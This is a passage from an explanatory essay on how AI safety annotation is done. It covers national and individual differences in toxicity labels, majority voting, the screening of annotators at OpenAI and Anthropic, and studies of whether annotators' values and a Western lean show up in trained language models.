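CREHate leads to a similar conclusion. Lee and colleagues put annotators into random groups of five, regardless of nationality, and compared the groups' majority labels. These groups disagreed on about 19% of the posts, while panels from two different countries disagreed on 21%. Most of the disagreement between countries would therefore have occurred between any two small panels. The national effect was larger for the most distant pair, Singapore and South Africa, which disagreed on 26%.

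Countries can differ in their average labels even when most disagreement is between people in the same country. Suppose 60% of people in country A and 40% in country B would flag a comment. Two people from A will disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). One person from A and one from B will disagree only slightly more often, 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

The variation can be divided in the same way. With equal numbers from each country, half the people flag the comment overall, and the variance of their yes-or-no answers is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each country's average differs from the overall average by 0.1, so the variance due to country is 0.1² = 0.01. Country therefore explains 0.01 / 0.25, or 4%, of the variance, even though the majorities in the two countries disagree.

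This is also why it is risky to predict one person's answer from a group average. In the example, knowing the country would raise the share of correct guesses only from 50% to 60%. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues added demographic information to models that predict how a particular annotator will label toxic comments. The predictions did not improve significantly. Saakyan and colleagues cite studies, including later work by Orlikowski's group, in which annotators' individual behaviour or moral values predicted safety labels better than demographics did.

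Joni Salminen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about nationality in their 2018 paper, *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, But More by Individual*.

These results are strong evidence that a single annotator can't represent a country, but weaker evidence that countries don't matter. The D3CODE percentages measure how strict people are in general, so they can miss disagreements about particular subjects. If one country's annotators are stricter about religion and another's are stricter about sexuality, the two countries could have the same average and still disagree about many comments.

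Labels can also differ between groups within one country. For the POPQUORN dataset, described in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) collected 45,000 annotations, including ratings of offensiveness and politeness, from 1,484 people who matched the US population in age, sex and race. The annotators' backgrounds significantly affected their judgements. One of the factors was education, which earlier research had seldom considered. A requester who replaced American graduates with Americans who had left school at 18 could therefore get different labels.

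*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), a statistical study of chatbot safety ratings, found that raters' race or ethnicity had no effect alone, but had strong effects in combination with gender or the severity of the conversation. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women gave AI-generated images higher harm scores than men did.

Davani and colleagues also measured the moral values of D3CODE participants by asking how far they agreed with 36 statements, such as one about comforting people in difficulty. Their answers gave scores for care, equality, proportionality, authority, loyalty and purity. Differences in care and purity helped explain why some regions were stricter than others, although both effects were small.

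Someone who scored one point higher on care than the average for their country rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. The estimated effect of a country's average care score was larger (0.27), but with only 21 countries, it was too uncertain to be statistically significant. The data therefore don't rule out an effect of national values as well as personal ones.

Annotators from the same country might agree more if they are asked about local standards instead of their personal opinions. Annotators for *Pluralis v0.1*, for example, judge whether a chatbot's answer encourages harm in the legal and social context of a particular country. Some disagreement is still likely with this approach. For *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), two native speakers from each country rated how culturally sensitive test items were in that country. Their agreement averaged 0.50 on weighted kappa, halfway between chance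 and perfect agreement.

### How majority voting enlarges a national difference

Return to the comment that 60% of people in A and 40% in B would flag. If a requester asks one person, the chance that the comment gets flagged is 20 percentage points higher in A than in B. Suppose the requester instead asks five people from one country and keeps the majority label. The comment is flagged if three, four or five of them object. If p is the share of people in the country who would flag it, and the five answer independently, the probability is:

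10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For country A, this gives 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683, or 68%. For country B, it gives 32%. The gap has grown from 20 points to about 37, although nobody's opinion has changed.

| People on the panel | Flagged by a panel from A | Flagged by a panel from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Requesters often add annotators to make labels more reliable. If the annotators all come from one country, adding more reduces the effect of chance and brings the labels closer to that country's majority view, which makes them more consistent but does nothing to represent people elsewhere.

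Majority voting can also shrink the gap. If 90% of people in A and 70% in B would flag a comment, the majority of a five-person panel would flag it 99% of the time in A and 84% in B, so the gap would fall from 20 points to about 15. With larger panels it would almost disappear, because most people in both countries would flag the comment. Majority voting therefore hides differences of degree but widens the gap when the two countries' majorities disagree.

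A mixed panel gives a result between the two. A panel of three people from A and two from B would flag the first comment 54% of the time, and a panel of two from A and three from B would flag it 46% of the time. If the requester kept the share of people who flagged the comment instead of the majority label, that share would average 0.6 for panels from A and 0.4 for panels from B, whatever their size.

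## How much of their own judgement can annotators put into a label?

The experiments on national differences asked people for their own opinions, but commercial requesters usually want labels that fit their policy. To get them, they can write detailed instructions, test applicants, hide questions with known answers among the real ones, refuse to pay for work they dislike, and delete the answers of people who often disagree with the rest. All of these methods catch careless work, but they can also remove honest opinions.

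Even similar projects differ in how much freedom they give annotators. In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic both described how they had collected preference comparisons for a chatbot, and they had made nearly opposite choices about how far annotators should use their own judgement.

### How OpenAI chose its contractors

Candidates to label data for InstructGPT had to show that they judged text much as OpenAI's researchers did. The researchers assembled prompts and answers and marked as sensitive those that might cause strong negative feelings. Toxic, sexual, violent or political text could qualify. They compared each candidate's decisions about what was sensitive with their own, and did the same with rankings of chatbot answers. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts that needed tact, and the researchers scored these from 1 to 7.

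Ouyang and colleagues also wanted people sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. For legal reasons, OpenAI could not hire by demographics, so it asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. A Bangladeshi candidate, for instance, could mention insults to religious minorities in Bangladesh and get credit for knowledge the researchers may have lacked.

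The cut-offs were 75% agreement on sensitive text, 75% on rankings and 6 out of 7 for the written replies. They were soft, and the researchers made the final choice by judgement. Still, three of the four criteria favoured candidates who thought like the researchers. A candidate could score badly because of carelessness, weak English or a sincere difference of opinion about what is offensive, and the researchers could not tell which from the score alone.

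### An entry test with 40 questions

A simple example shows how strongly such a test can filter opinions. A requester gives applicants 40 comments to mark as offensive or not, and accepts anyone who matches its own answers on at least 30. If an applicant agrees with the requester with probability p on each comment, independently of the others, the chance of passing is:

P(pass) = sum, for k from 30 to 40, of C(40, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁴⁰⁻ᵏ

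Here, k is the number of matching answers, and C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 40 comments match.

| How often the applicant agrees with the requester | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 63% | 7.7% |
| 65% | 12.1% |
| 73% | 46.8% |
| 80% | 83.9% |
| 90% | 99.9% |

Someone who agrees 80% of the time is about seven times as likely to pass as someone who agrees 65% of the time. If 50 people of each kind apply, about 42 of the first kind and six of the second will pass. People with the less welcome opinions would then be half of the applicants but only 13% of the workforce.

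In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, its researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A person who agreed with the requester that often would fail this test, which has a 75% cut-off, slightly more than half the time. Judging summaries is a different task, but the cut-off may require closer agreement than the researchers have among themselves.

Screening applicants for agreement with the requester changes the mix of countries less than it changes the mix of people hired within each country. In a hypothetical country A, 60% of applicants agree with the requester 80% of the time and the other 40% agree 65% of the time. In country B, the proportions are reversed. About 55% of applicants from A pass, compared with 41% from B. If equal numbers apply, A supplies 57% of the workforce, so both countries remain well represented. But the group that agrees 80% of the time makes up 82%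 of the people hired from B, compared with 40% of B's applicants.

A requester can therefore hire from many countries and still get people who think alike. The Filipino and Bangladeshi contractors who worked on InstructGPT may have been closer in outlook to OpenAI's researchers than most people in their countries are.

### Instructions that settle the answer in advance

OpenAI's instructions further limited how far contractors could apply their own values. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to read a partner's private messages, and one answer explains how while the other declines. When labeling training data, contractors had to put helpfulness first, so a contractor would have to rank the explanation higher even if she thought giving it was wrong. In the final evaluation, where truthfulness and harmlessness came first, she would rank the refusal higher.

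In both cases, she could tick a box to say that the explanation gave harmful advice. However, Chalkidis found no mention of OpenAI using these boxes to train the reward model, so her objection may have had no effect on the chatbot.

The evaluation instructions left more room for judgement. Contractors could prefer a much more helpful answer that was only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medicine or law. They had to decide for themselves what "slightly" meant. For borderline cases, OpenAI told them to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

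Some of the rules also depended on where a person lived. An answer was supposed to avoid promoting illegal activity, but the published excerpt has no rule on whose law applies. Advice on brewing beer at home would pass in most countries but might fail in one that bans alcohol. The instructions did include some international awareness, with a reminder that "football" shouldn't mean American football.

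OpenAI at first asked contractors whether an answer was potentially harmful. It later replaced this question with ones about specific features, such as whether the answer contained sexual content or denigrated a protected class, because the contractors had to speculate too much about how people would use the text. People with different values are more likely to agree that a passage is sexual than that it is harmful. But "protected class" is a term from American discrimination law and may have meant little to a contractor in Dhaka.

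Instructions to annotators can also affect how the finished chatbot answers. OpenAI told its contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction partly caused such hedging, but they did not test the idea. They say InstructGPT learned their own preferences too, because they wrote the instructions and answered the contractors' questions about difficult cases.

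### Anthropic's looser approach

Anthropic largely let its mostly American workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and did not remove people for disagreeing with its researchers. The researchers hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller dataset with stricter checks. They also guessed that people who wrote well would judge a chatbot's answers well, so they spot-checked the workers' writing instead of their choices.

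When Anthropic's researchers later compared their own choices with their workers', they agreed only about 63% of the time on average. Someone who agreed that often would have about an 8% chance of passing the 40-question test above. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but a strict entry test could have removed many of Anthropic's workers.

Random choices between two answers would agree 50% of the time, so 63% is low. The workers may have had different values from the researchers, or many pairs of answers may have been about equally good. Some workers also missed obvious faults. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that they often preferred answers with broken web links. This is more likely because they didn't check the links than because they had different values.

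Anthropic used other filters besides location. It invited Mechanical Turk workers with "master" status, which Amazon gave to people with a strong record, and banned a few whose work was very poor. It told workers that "lying isn't helpful". It also discarded comparisons in which a worker chose the weakest available preference, so judgements that two answers differed little were not used.

Even so, reward models trained on the data did far better than ordinary language models on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that Anthropic's researchers had written. A requester can get labels that a model can learn from without choosing annotators for their agreement with its staff.

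### Effects that nobody intended

Instructions can bias labels even when the requester has no opinion to promote, because annotators sometimes rely too heavily on the examples in them. Eckman and colleagues cite a study by Parmar and colleagues (2023), which found that this can make a model look better than it is. If annotators copy the same few examples when they write both the training data and the test, a model that has learned those patterns will do well on the test but may fail on more varied material.

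In surveys, people tend to leave out less common examples when a question lists only common ones. The examples in labelling instructions could affect safety data in a similar way. If all the examples of hate speech in an American requester's instructions involve race, an annotator in India may hesitate to flag an insult about caste, even though she recognises it immediately.

The layout of a task also affects the labels. Kern and colleagues (2023) had some annotators judge on one screen whether a tweet was hateful and whether it was offensive, and had others answer the two questions on separate screens. The annotators with two screens flagged more tweets. In another study, annotators became less likely to flag tweets as they worked through the list. Neither result depends on where the annotators lived or what the requester believed.

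Survey respondents often skip definitions, especially for words they think they already know, and most people think they know what "offensive" means. This may be one reason why giving annotators a written definition reduced the differences between regions in D3CODE but did not remove them.

### Hidden questions, rejected work and outliers

Many requesters mix items with known answers into the real work and remove people who get too many wrong. This makes sense for labelling a photograph of a bicycle, but on a question of opinion, the "known" answer may just be the requester's opinion.

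The choice of test items strongly affects which annotators pass. If D3CODE had replaced its clearly inoffensive test comments with the one about the Roman Catholic Church and counted "not offensive" as correct, all five annotators from traditional countries that value self-expression would have failed.

Workers can't tell which questions are tests, so it is safest to answer every question as the requester would. The risk of rejection adds to this pressure. For example, a worker might earn 10 cents for each accepted label, and the requester might reject any label that differs from its own. If she thinks a comment is harmless but believes there is a 70% chance that the requester considers it toxic, an honest answer earns her 3 cents on average, while calling it toxic earns 7 cents.

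An annotator may also need to protect her record. Munir and colleagues report that requesters commonly choose workers by their past accuracy, speed and agreement with other workers.

Requesters can filter annotators again after the work is finished by removing those whose answers are unusual. If nine annotators call a comment harmless and one calls it an insult, 36 of the 45 possible pairs of annotators agree, or 80%. Removing the one who disagreed raises agreement to 100%, whether she was careless or was the only one who recognised a local slur. Munir and colleagues argue that standard measures such as Krippendorff's alpha encourage requesters to treat this kind of agreement as quality.

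### Guessing what the client wants

For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Milagros Miceli and two colleagues spent several weeks in 2019 at annotation firms in Buenos Aires and Sofia. They also interviewed 24 people, including annotators, managers and the engineers who use such labels.

One team in Buenos Aires had to count and classify the vehicles in a video of a petrol station. The potential client had set no categories, so the team had to decide whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category. A quality analyst said, "We try to guess what the client would value the most". A colleague recalled feeling certain of her interpretation on an earlier project until the client rejected it, and she concluded that she had been wrong all along.

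Workers at a firm in Sofia, nearly all of them refugees from the Middle East, sorted photographs of faces by age, sex and ethnicity. The client had supplied seven ethnic labels: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. None was specifically for people from the Middle East. Yet the worker who managed the project called it easy and said nobody had asked him any questions about it. The founder said the firm usually obeyed the client when a label was in doubt.

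At both firms, people took their questions to a superior more often than they discussed them with one another. Managers and workers defined quality in much the same way, as doing what the client expects.

It is less clear that the workers were hiding opinions of their own. Most said the labels were self-evident, so they may have agreed with the labels. Miceli and her colleagues think the workers had come to see the client's authority as natural. The interviews aren't enough to tell which is right, partly because many of the workers in Sofia spoke limited English and the firm's founder had helped select them. The researchers had also chosen firms with clear hierarchies, where they expected power to be easier to observe. The projects they describe involved labelling images, not judging harmful text.

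On open platforms, a worker may have no supervisor to ask. Munir and colleagues cite three studies for their claim that fear of losing pay makes workers guess, but they do not estimate how often. Guessing occurs in both kinds of work, but nobody knows how many safety labels it has changed.

### Contractors who skipped the entry test

One OpenAI comparison helps show whether screening matters. The company hired a second group of contractors through the same vendors without giving them the entry test, and used none of their labels for training. This group preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened contractors did.

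They also agreed with one another more. Their agreement was 77.3%, give or take 1.3 points, compared with 72.6%, give or take 1.5 points, for the screened group. This is the opposite of what the 40-question example would predict. Two people who choose between two options agree if both match the requester or both differ from it. Before the test, the mixed group of applicants matches the requester 72.5% of the time on average, so two of them agree 60% of the time:

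0.725² + 0.275² = 0.60

Those who pass match it about 78% of the time, which raises their agreement with one another to 66%.

OpenAI does not explain why it found the opposite. The two groups may have judged different prompts. The held-out labellers may also have shared opinions that differed from the researchers', which would make them agree with each other more. The result is still evidence against the idea that the entry test produced an unusually uniform group.

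The experiment is much weaker evidence that screening had no effect on values. The screened contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time, and GPT-3 often failed to answer the question. People who disagree about religion or sex can still agree that a clear answer is better than a rambling one. Few of the prompts were sensitive, and the held-out labellers probably followed similar instructions. In the conference version of their paper, Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and say more work is needed on subjects people disagree about.

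They also divided their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted the left-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. Differences between contractors therefore had a small effect. But this experiment seems to have included only people who had passed the entry test, so it can't show how well the models would have predicted the choices of people who failed.

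### The case for consistent labels

Requesters have good reasons to limit annotators' discretion. If two people label the same insult differently, a classifier trained on their work may treat similar comments inconsistently. Outsiders can also read and criticise a written policy, which is hard to do with the private intuitions of several hundred workers.

The founder of the firm in Sofia said that problems with labels come less from laziness than from different interpretations of a task. For example, she said, two careful people may disagree about where a dent in a damaged car begins and how serious it is. Annotators at both firms said that clear instructions and fewer categories made their work easier, and many felt overwhelmed without them.

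The argument is more convincing for labelling dents than for labelling harm. Labels can be consistent and still one-sided, and stricter checks will not correct a policy that overlooks insults common in Kenya or treats ordinary religious speech in Egypt as hateful. If controls are strict enough, moving the work from Nairobi to Manila might change the labels less than rewriting the instructions would.

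Outsiders can criticise a developer's policy for annotators only if the developer publishes it. OpenAI explained in 2022 how its contractors should choose between helpfulness and harmlessness. Chalkidis found no such explanation in OpenAI's documents for GPT-4 or later models up to GPT-5.

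## Do annotators' values reach the finished model?

Annotators can influence a finished model. In controlled experiments, ratings from different groups of people produced models with small but measurable differences. Ordinary preference data, however, did little to change models' positions on subjects such as abortion. It is much less clear whether an annotator's country affects the model. Most models researchers have tested are closer to Western opinion than to opinion elsewhere, but American annotators are only one possible reason.

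### How the mix of annotators can reverse an answer

Suppose an annotator pool contains two groups who disagree about two answers to the same question. People in the first group choose answer A with a probability of 0.3, and people in the second choose it with a probability of 0.8. If the first group makes up 70% of the pool, A wins 45% of the comparisons:

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.45

A reward model that fits these comparisons will score A slightly below B, with a gap of ln(0.45 / 0.55) = −0.20, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the two groups were the same size and everyone's preferences stayed the same, A would win 55% of the comparisons and score 0.20 above B.

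RLHF turns this narrow lead into a large one. The chatbot earns the answer's score minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point. Let x be the probability that it gives answer A, and suppose both answers were equally likely at first. Training then tries to maximise:

x r_A + (1 − x) r_B − β [ x ln(2x) + (1 − x) ln(2(1 − x)) ]

The maximum is where ln(x / (1 − x)) equals the score gap divided by β, the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.05 and the gap is 0.20, the result is 4. e⁴ is about 55, so the chatbot gives the favoured answer about 55 times as often as the other, or 98% of the time.

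| First group's share of the pool | Comparisons that A wins | How often the chatbot gives A |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 45% | 2% |
| 65% | 47.5% | 12% |
| 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 88% |
| 50% | 55% | 98% |

When the first group's share of annotators is near the tipping point of 60%, replacing one annotator in ten can reverse the chatbot's usual answer. Further from that point, changes in the mix matter less. Raising the group's share from 70% to 90%, for example, would only strengthen B's lead.

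The mix of annotators also can't change the winner if most people in both groups prefer the same answer. If 65% of one group and 75% of the other choose A, A wins in any combination of the two. National averages usually differ by less than individuals do, so many comparisons would have the same winner if the annotators came from another country.

The example assumes that only two answers are possible, that everyone judges equally often, that the reward model learns the pool's preference on this question exactly, and that training continues until the chatbot reaches the maximum. In practice, a reward model may be trained on a single comparison for a prompt and has to generalise from similar ones, and developers often stop training earlier. The 98% is therefore a limit under these assumptions rather than a forecast. OpenAI's weaker penalty for InstructGPT (0.02) would put the limit above 99.9%.

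### Training the same model on different people's ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested whether such differences survive training. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five of a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness.

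The researchers then trained separate copies of seven models on ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and White or Black participants. They used the same number of ratings from both groups in each pair. They trained the models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a chatbot using preference comparisons, without a separate reward model.

| Ratings used for training | Effect on the model's answers | p-value |
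|---|---|---|
| Women's instead of men's | Toxicity 0.035 lower | 0.002 |
| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness 0.049 higher | 0.010 |
| White instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness 0.046 higher | 0.001 |

These effects were about three to five percentage points. Women had rated the original answers as more toxic than men had, and liberals had rated them as less emotionally aware than conservatives had. In each case, the model trained on the harsher group's ratings scored better on the quality being rated. The effects were also narrow, in that training on women's toxicity ratings made no detectable difference to emotional awareness.

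Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the trained models' answers. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that a group's ratings can change a model, but it doesn't show that women would prefer the model trained on women's ratings.

How disagreement among annotators was handled had a larger effect than which group's ratings were used. Compared with no training, keeping every toxicity rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, averaging the ratings by 0.229, using the majority label by 0.158, and keeping only unanimous ratings by 0.039. The difference between keeping every rating and using the majority label was 0.084, more than twice the difference between training on women's and men's ratings.

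The amount of data may explain some of this. Participants disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers, so requiring unanimity discards most of them. But averaging and majority voting both reduce several ratings to one, and averaging still did much better, so losing information about how strongly people disagreed probably matters too.

Ali and colleagues did not train separate models on American and German ratings. To test the effect of country directly, researchers would have to give, for instance, Kenyans and Americans the same instructions and the same answers to judge, then train a copy of the same model on each group's ratings.

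### When does a model acquire its values?

Annotators can influence a chatbot by writing sample answers or by comparing answers. The sample answers seem to affect its positions on moral and political questions more than the comparisons do.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four Llama and Qwen models through both stages of training and saved copies along the way. They asked every copy 550 questions on 11 subjects, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o then classified each answer as supporting the subject, opposing it or taking no side. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

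The models' answers shifted toward the positions in the sample answers very early in training. WildChat is a collection of real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, and about 72% of its relevant examples took no side. Training the smallest Llama model on it raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Alpaca is a collection of machine-written examples, 67% of which were supportive. Training on it raised the same model's probability of supporting immigration by 0.15 and hardly affected its neutrality. Both collections are meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold particular views on immigration.

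Training on preference comparisons changed the models' positions much less. The researchers used UltraFeedback, whose preferences came from GPT-4, and Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, which came mainly from Americans. The models' positions on abortion stayed almost the same with either dataset. With UltraFeedback, the probability of a supportive answer on abortion, immigration or climate change rose by 0.01 to 0.27, depending on the subject and training method. Bhatia and colleagues call such changes minimal, which slightly understates the largest.

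The researchers found that the effect was small because the two answers in most comparisons took similar positions and differed mainly in length, tone or style. An annotator in Manila who holds strong views on abortion can't pass them on by choosing between two answers that both avoid the question.

To find out what would happen with a real choice of values, the researchers had a model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They labelled the supportive answers as better in one version of the data and the opposing answers as better in the other. The outcome depended on the training method:

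- Proximal policy optimisation, the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT, left the smallest Llama model's support for immigration almost unchanged in both versions.
- DPO raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.53 when supportive answers won. When opposing answers won, the model moved only part of the way towards them.
- SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO, raised the probability by 0.15 when supportive answers won.

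The first result corrects the worked example, in which a small lead took over nearly all of the output. The penalty for moving away from the starting point kept the real model close to its earlier answers, and a weaker penalty allowed larger changes. Chalkidis argues that what a model learns depends far more on objectives and data than on the details of the training algorithm. The experiment suggests that the algorithm can also matter a great deal, since the data were the same each time.

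The largest model that Bhatia and colleagues trained had eight billion parameters, so commercial chatbots may behave differently. If these findings hold for larger models, researchers should pay more attention to who writes the sample answers. InstructGPT's contractors wrote sample answers as well as ranking outputs, and the answers may have given them more influence over the model's opinions than the rankings did.

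### Annotators in the Global South, models closer to the West

Many annotators live in poorer countries, so one might expect chatbots to share some of the opinions common there. Early studies found the reverse.

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked an Anthropic model 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international polls. They compared the probability the model gave each answer with the share of people in each country who had chosen it. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

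Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of RLHF training and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. The model's human feedback came mainly from North Americans. If these annotators had caused the resemblance, more training on their preferences should probably have increased it.

The model's answers weren't typical of Americans either. Given a choice between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model assigned the economy a probability of about 1%. In the surveys, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

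The following year, Tao and colleagues used ten survey questions to place five of OpenAI's GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel map of cultural values. The models clustered near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

For *NLPositionality* (2023), Santy, Liang and colleagues asked people to judge particular cases instead of comparing models with national surveys. They drew 300 everyday actions from the Social Chemistry dataset and 300 statements from DynaHate, a hate speech dataset. Volunteers from 87 countries rated how acceptable the actions were and whether the statements were hateful. The researchers then correlated each group's average ratings with the datasets' labels and the models' judgements, with 1 meaning a perfect correlation.

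| Where the volunteers had lived longest | Ratings of everyday actions | Correlation with Social Chemistry's labels | Correlation with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Confucian countries | 528 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Baltic countries | 140 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| African and Islamic countries | 316 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Latin America | 281 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

The number of ratings explains some of these differences. English-speaking volunteers supplied about 28 ratings per action, whereas Latin Americans supplied about one. An average of 28 opinions varies much less by chance than one person's opinion, so it would correlate better with the labels even if the two groups held identical views. This can't explain everything, because the Baltic group supplied even fewer ratings than the Latin Americans and had a much higher correlation. The result for Confucian countries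 also suggests that "Western" is too simple a description of GPT-4's judgements.

Santy and colleagues found that the labels in datasets closely matched the judgments of the kinds of people who had originally labelled them. This is evidence that annotators' outlooks enter the data, but it doesn't show how much of those outlooks a model retains.

### What happens during tuning

Most of these studies examined finished models, so they can't show which stage of training produced the Western lean. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared models before and after tuning, using 245 of the questions Durmus's team had collected, along with people's answers in seven countries.

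The table shows how much closer Llama 2 was to American opinion than to opinion in each of the other countries. A negative number means it was closer to the other country's opinion.

| Compared with | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3% | 4.5% |
| China | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| Nigeria | −2.5% | 3.5% |

Tuning moved the other chat models in the same direction. The differences are small, but all the models began closer to Nigeria than to the United States and ended closer to the United States. The comparisons with Germany and Australia did not change significantly.

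Human annotators supplied the preferences for only one of the four chat models, Llama 2 Chat. GPT-4 supplied them for Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr. Tuning can therefore bring a model closer to American opinion even when no person compares its answers. But GPT-4 had learned from human feedback, so some of its annotators' values may have reached the other three models through it. OpenAI has not said where those annotators lived.

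Ryan and colleagues also tested Starling's reward model. They had it score each of 181 countries as the answer to 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. On average, only Morocco scored higher than the United States. The model's ranking of about 20 countries also correlated closely (0.93) with Americans' opinions of them in a 2017 Gallup poll.

The chatbot trained with this reward model did not pick up its ranking of countries, and its answers about them stayed close to those of the model it was built on. The researchers think this happened because the training prompts included few questions about countries, so the reward model's ranking had little effect on training. An annotator's preference can therefore influence the reward model without reaching the finished chatbot.

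### Do newer models still lean West?

Studies from 2026 mostly find the same lean, but they also show how easily the wording of a test can change a model's position.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the study by Tao and colleagues with 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several from China. Ten answered enough questions to appear on the map, all in the half that values self-expression. They then asked each question in 30 versions and in friendly, neutral and combative tones. Changing the tone moved one model by as much as 2.4 points on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries.

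They measured the reliability of each model's answers to each question with this ratio:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between wordings) / variation between models

The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question (42%), so for those the researchers could not reliably tell one model from another. This is a good reason to distrust a claim that Claude is closer to Sweden than GPT-4o is, but it is weaker evidence about whether models lean West in general. If every model gave the same Western answer, there would be no variation between models, and even a little noise would make the ratio enormous.

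In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models across 13 combinations of language and country: Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the questions were in the local language without naming the country, three of the four models gave answers slightly further from local opinion than their English answers.

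The models did better when the researchers asked them to predict how a person from a given country would answer. For GPT-5.4, the average distance from local opinion fell from 0.343 to 0.270, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model can therefore contain information about opinion in Egypt or India that its default answers don't reflect. That information is limited, though, since about four-fifths of the distance remained. In the 2023 study, such prompts also produced exaggerations. When Durmus's team asked the Anthropic model to answer as a Russian would, it gave a 74% probability to calling sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable, an answer that only about 31% of Russians gave.

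Two other studies avoided multiple-choice questions. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) reports on 840 responses from versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini to personal dilemmas set in ten countries. The models gave more individualist advice than survey answers in those countries would suggest. The average difference was 0.76 points on the study's scale, and the largest was for Nigeria (1.85). Japan was the only country for which the models were less individualist than the survey, apparently because they relied on an old stereotype. The lean toward individualism was strongest in dilemmas about marriage and gender roles and reversed in those about authority at work.

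*Location Not Found* (2026) tests 32 models on open-ended questions whose answers depend on an unstated location. American answers made up 26% of the possible answers in the data but 50% of the answers the models gave. The gap ranged from almost nothing for Falcon 3 to 42 percentage points for Grok 4. Assuming a user lives in America is different from reflecting American values, but both make a chatbot less suitable for someone in Lagos.

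### Why don't models resemble their annotators' countries?

The text used in the first stage of training probably explains part of the Western lean. Much of it is in English, and Ryan's team found that models' opinions of other countries stayed the same when later training did not cover the subject. But the team also found that untuned models were closer to Nigeria than to the United States on its survey questions. If the original text explained the whole lean, the lean should have appeared before tuning.

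Durmus's team points out that tuned models tend to put most of their probability on one answer, while untuned models spread it more evenly. This complicates comparisons between the two, because an even spread can look like the opinions of a divided country even if the model has learned nothing about that country. Some of the movement away from Nigeria may come from this change in confidence.

Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that training text is the explanation, because the Chinese Qwen models fell on the self-expression side of the map and the Arabic model AceGPT did not move towards Arab countries. This evidence is weak because AceGPT refused so many questions that the researchers could not place it properly, and because they asked all the questions in English. Chinese and Arabic models may also have learned from large amounts of English text or from answers written by American models.

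Anthropic relied on American annotators, and they may have contributed to its early model's lean towards American opinion, but they need not have been the main cause. The amount of feedback made little difference in Anthropic's test, and the lean also grew in models that learned preferences from GPT-4.

The requester's instructions and screening could produce the same lean wherever the annotators came from. Most of the InstructGPT contractors who reported a nationality were probably from the Global South, but Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that models tuned on human feedback came closest to the opinions of wealthier, better-educated and more liberal Americans. They compared the models only with groups in the United States, however, so the models could have been even closer to educated Filipinos. To isolate the effect of instructions, researchers would need to have the same annotators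 judge the same answers under two policies, then train a model on each set of judgments.

Flaws in the surveys are a problem, but probably not the whole explanation. Models' answers change with the order and format of the options. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) describes another problem, which arises when a high number means strong agreement on some questions and strong disagreement on others. A model that reads such a scale in the wrong direction could rank two countries backwards on religiosity even if it has learned which one is more religious.

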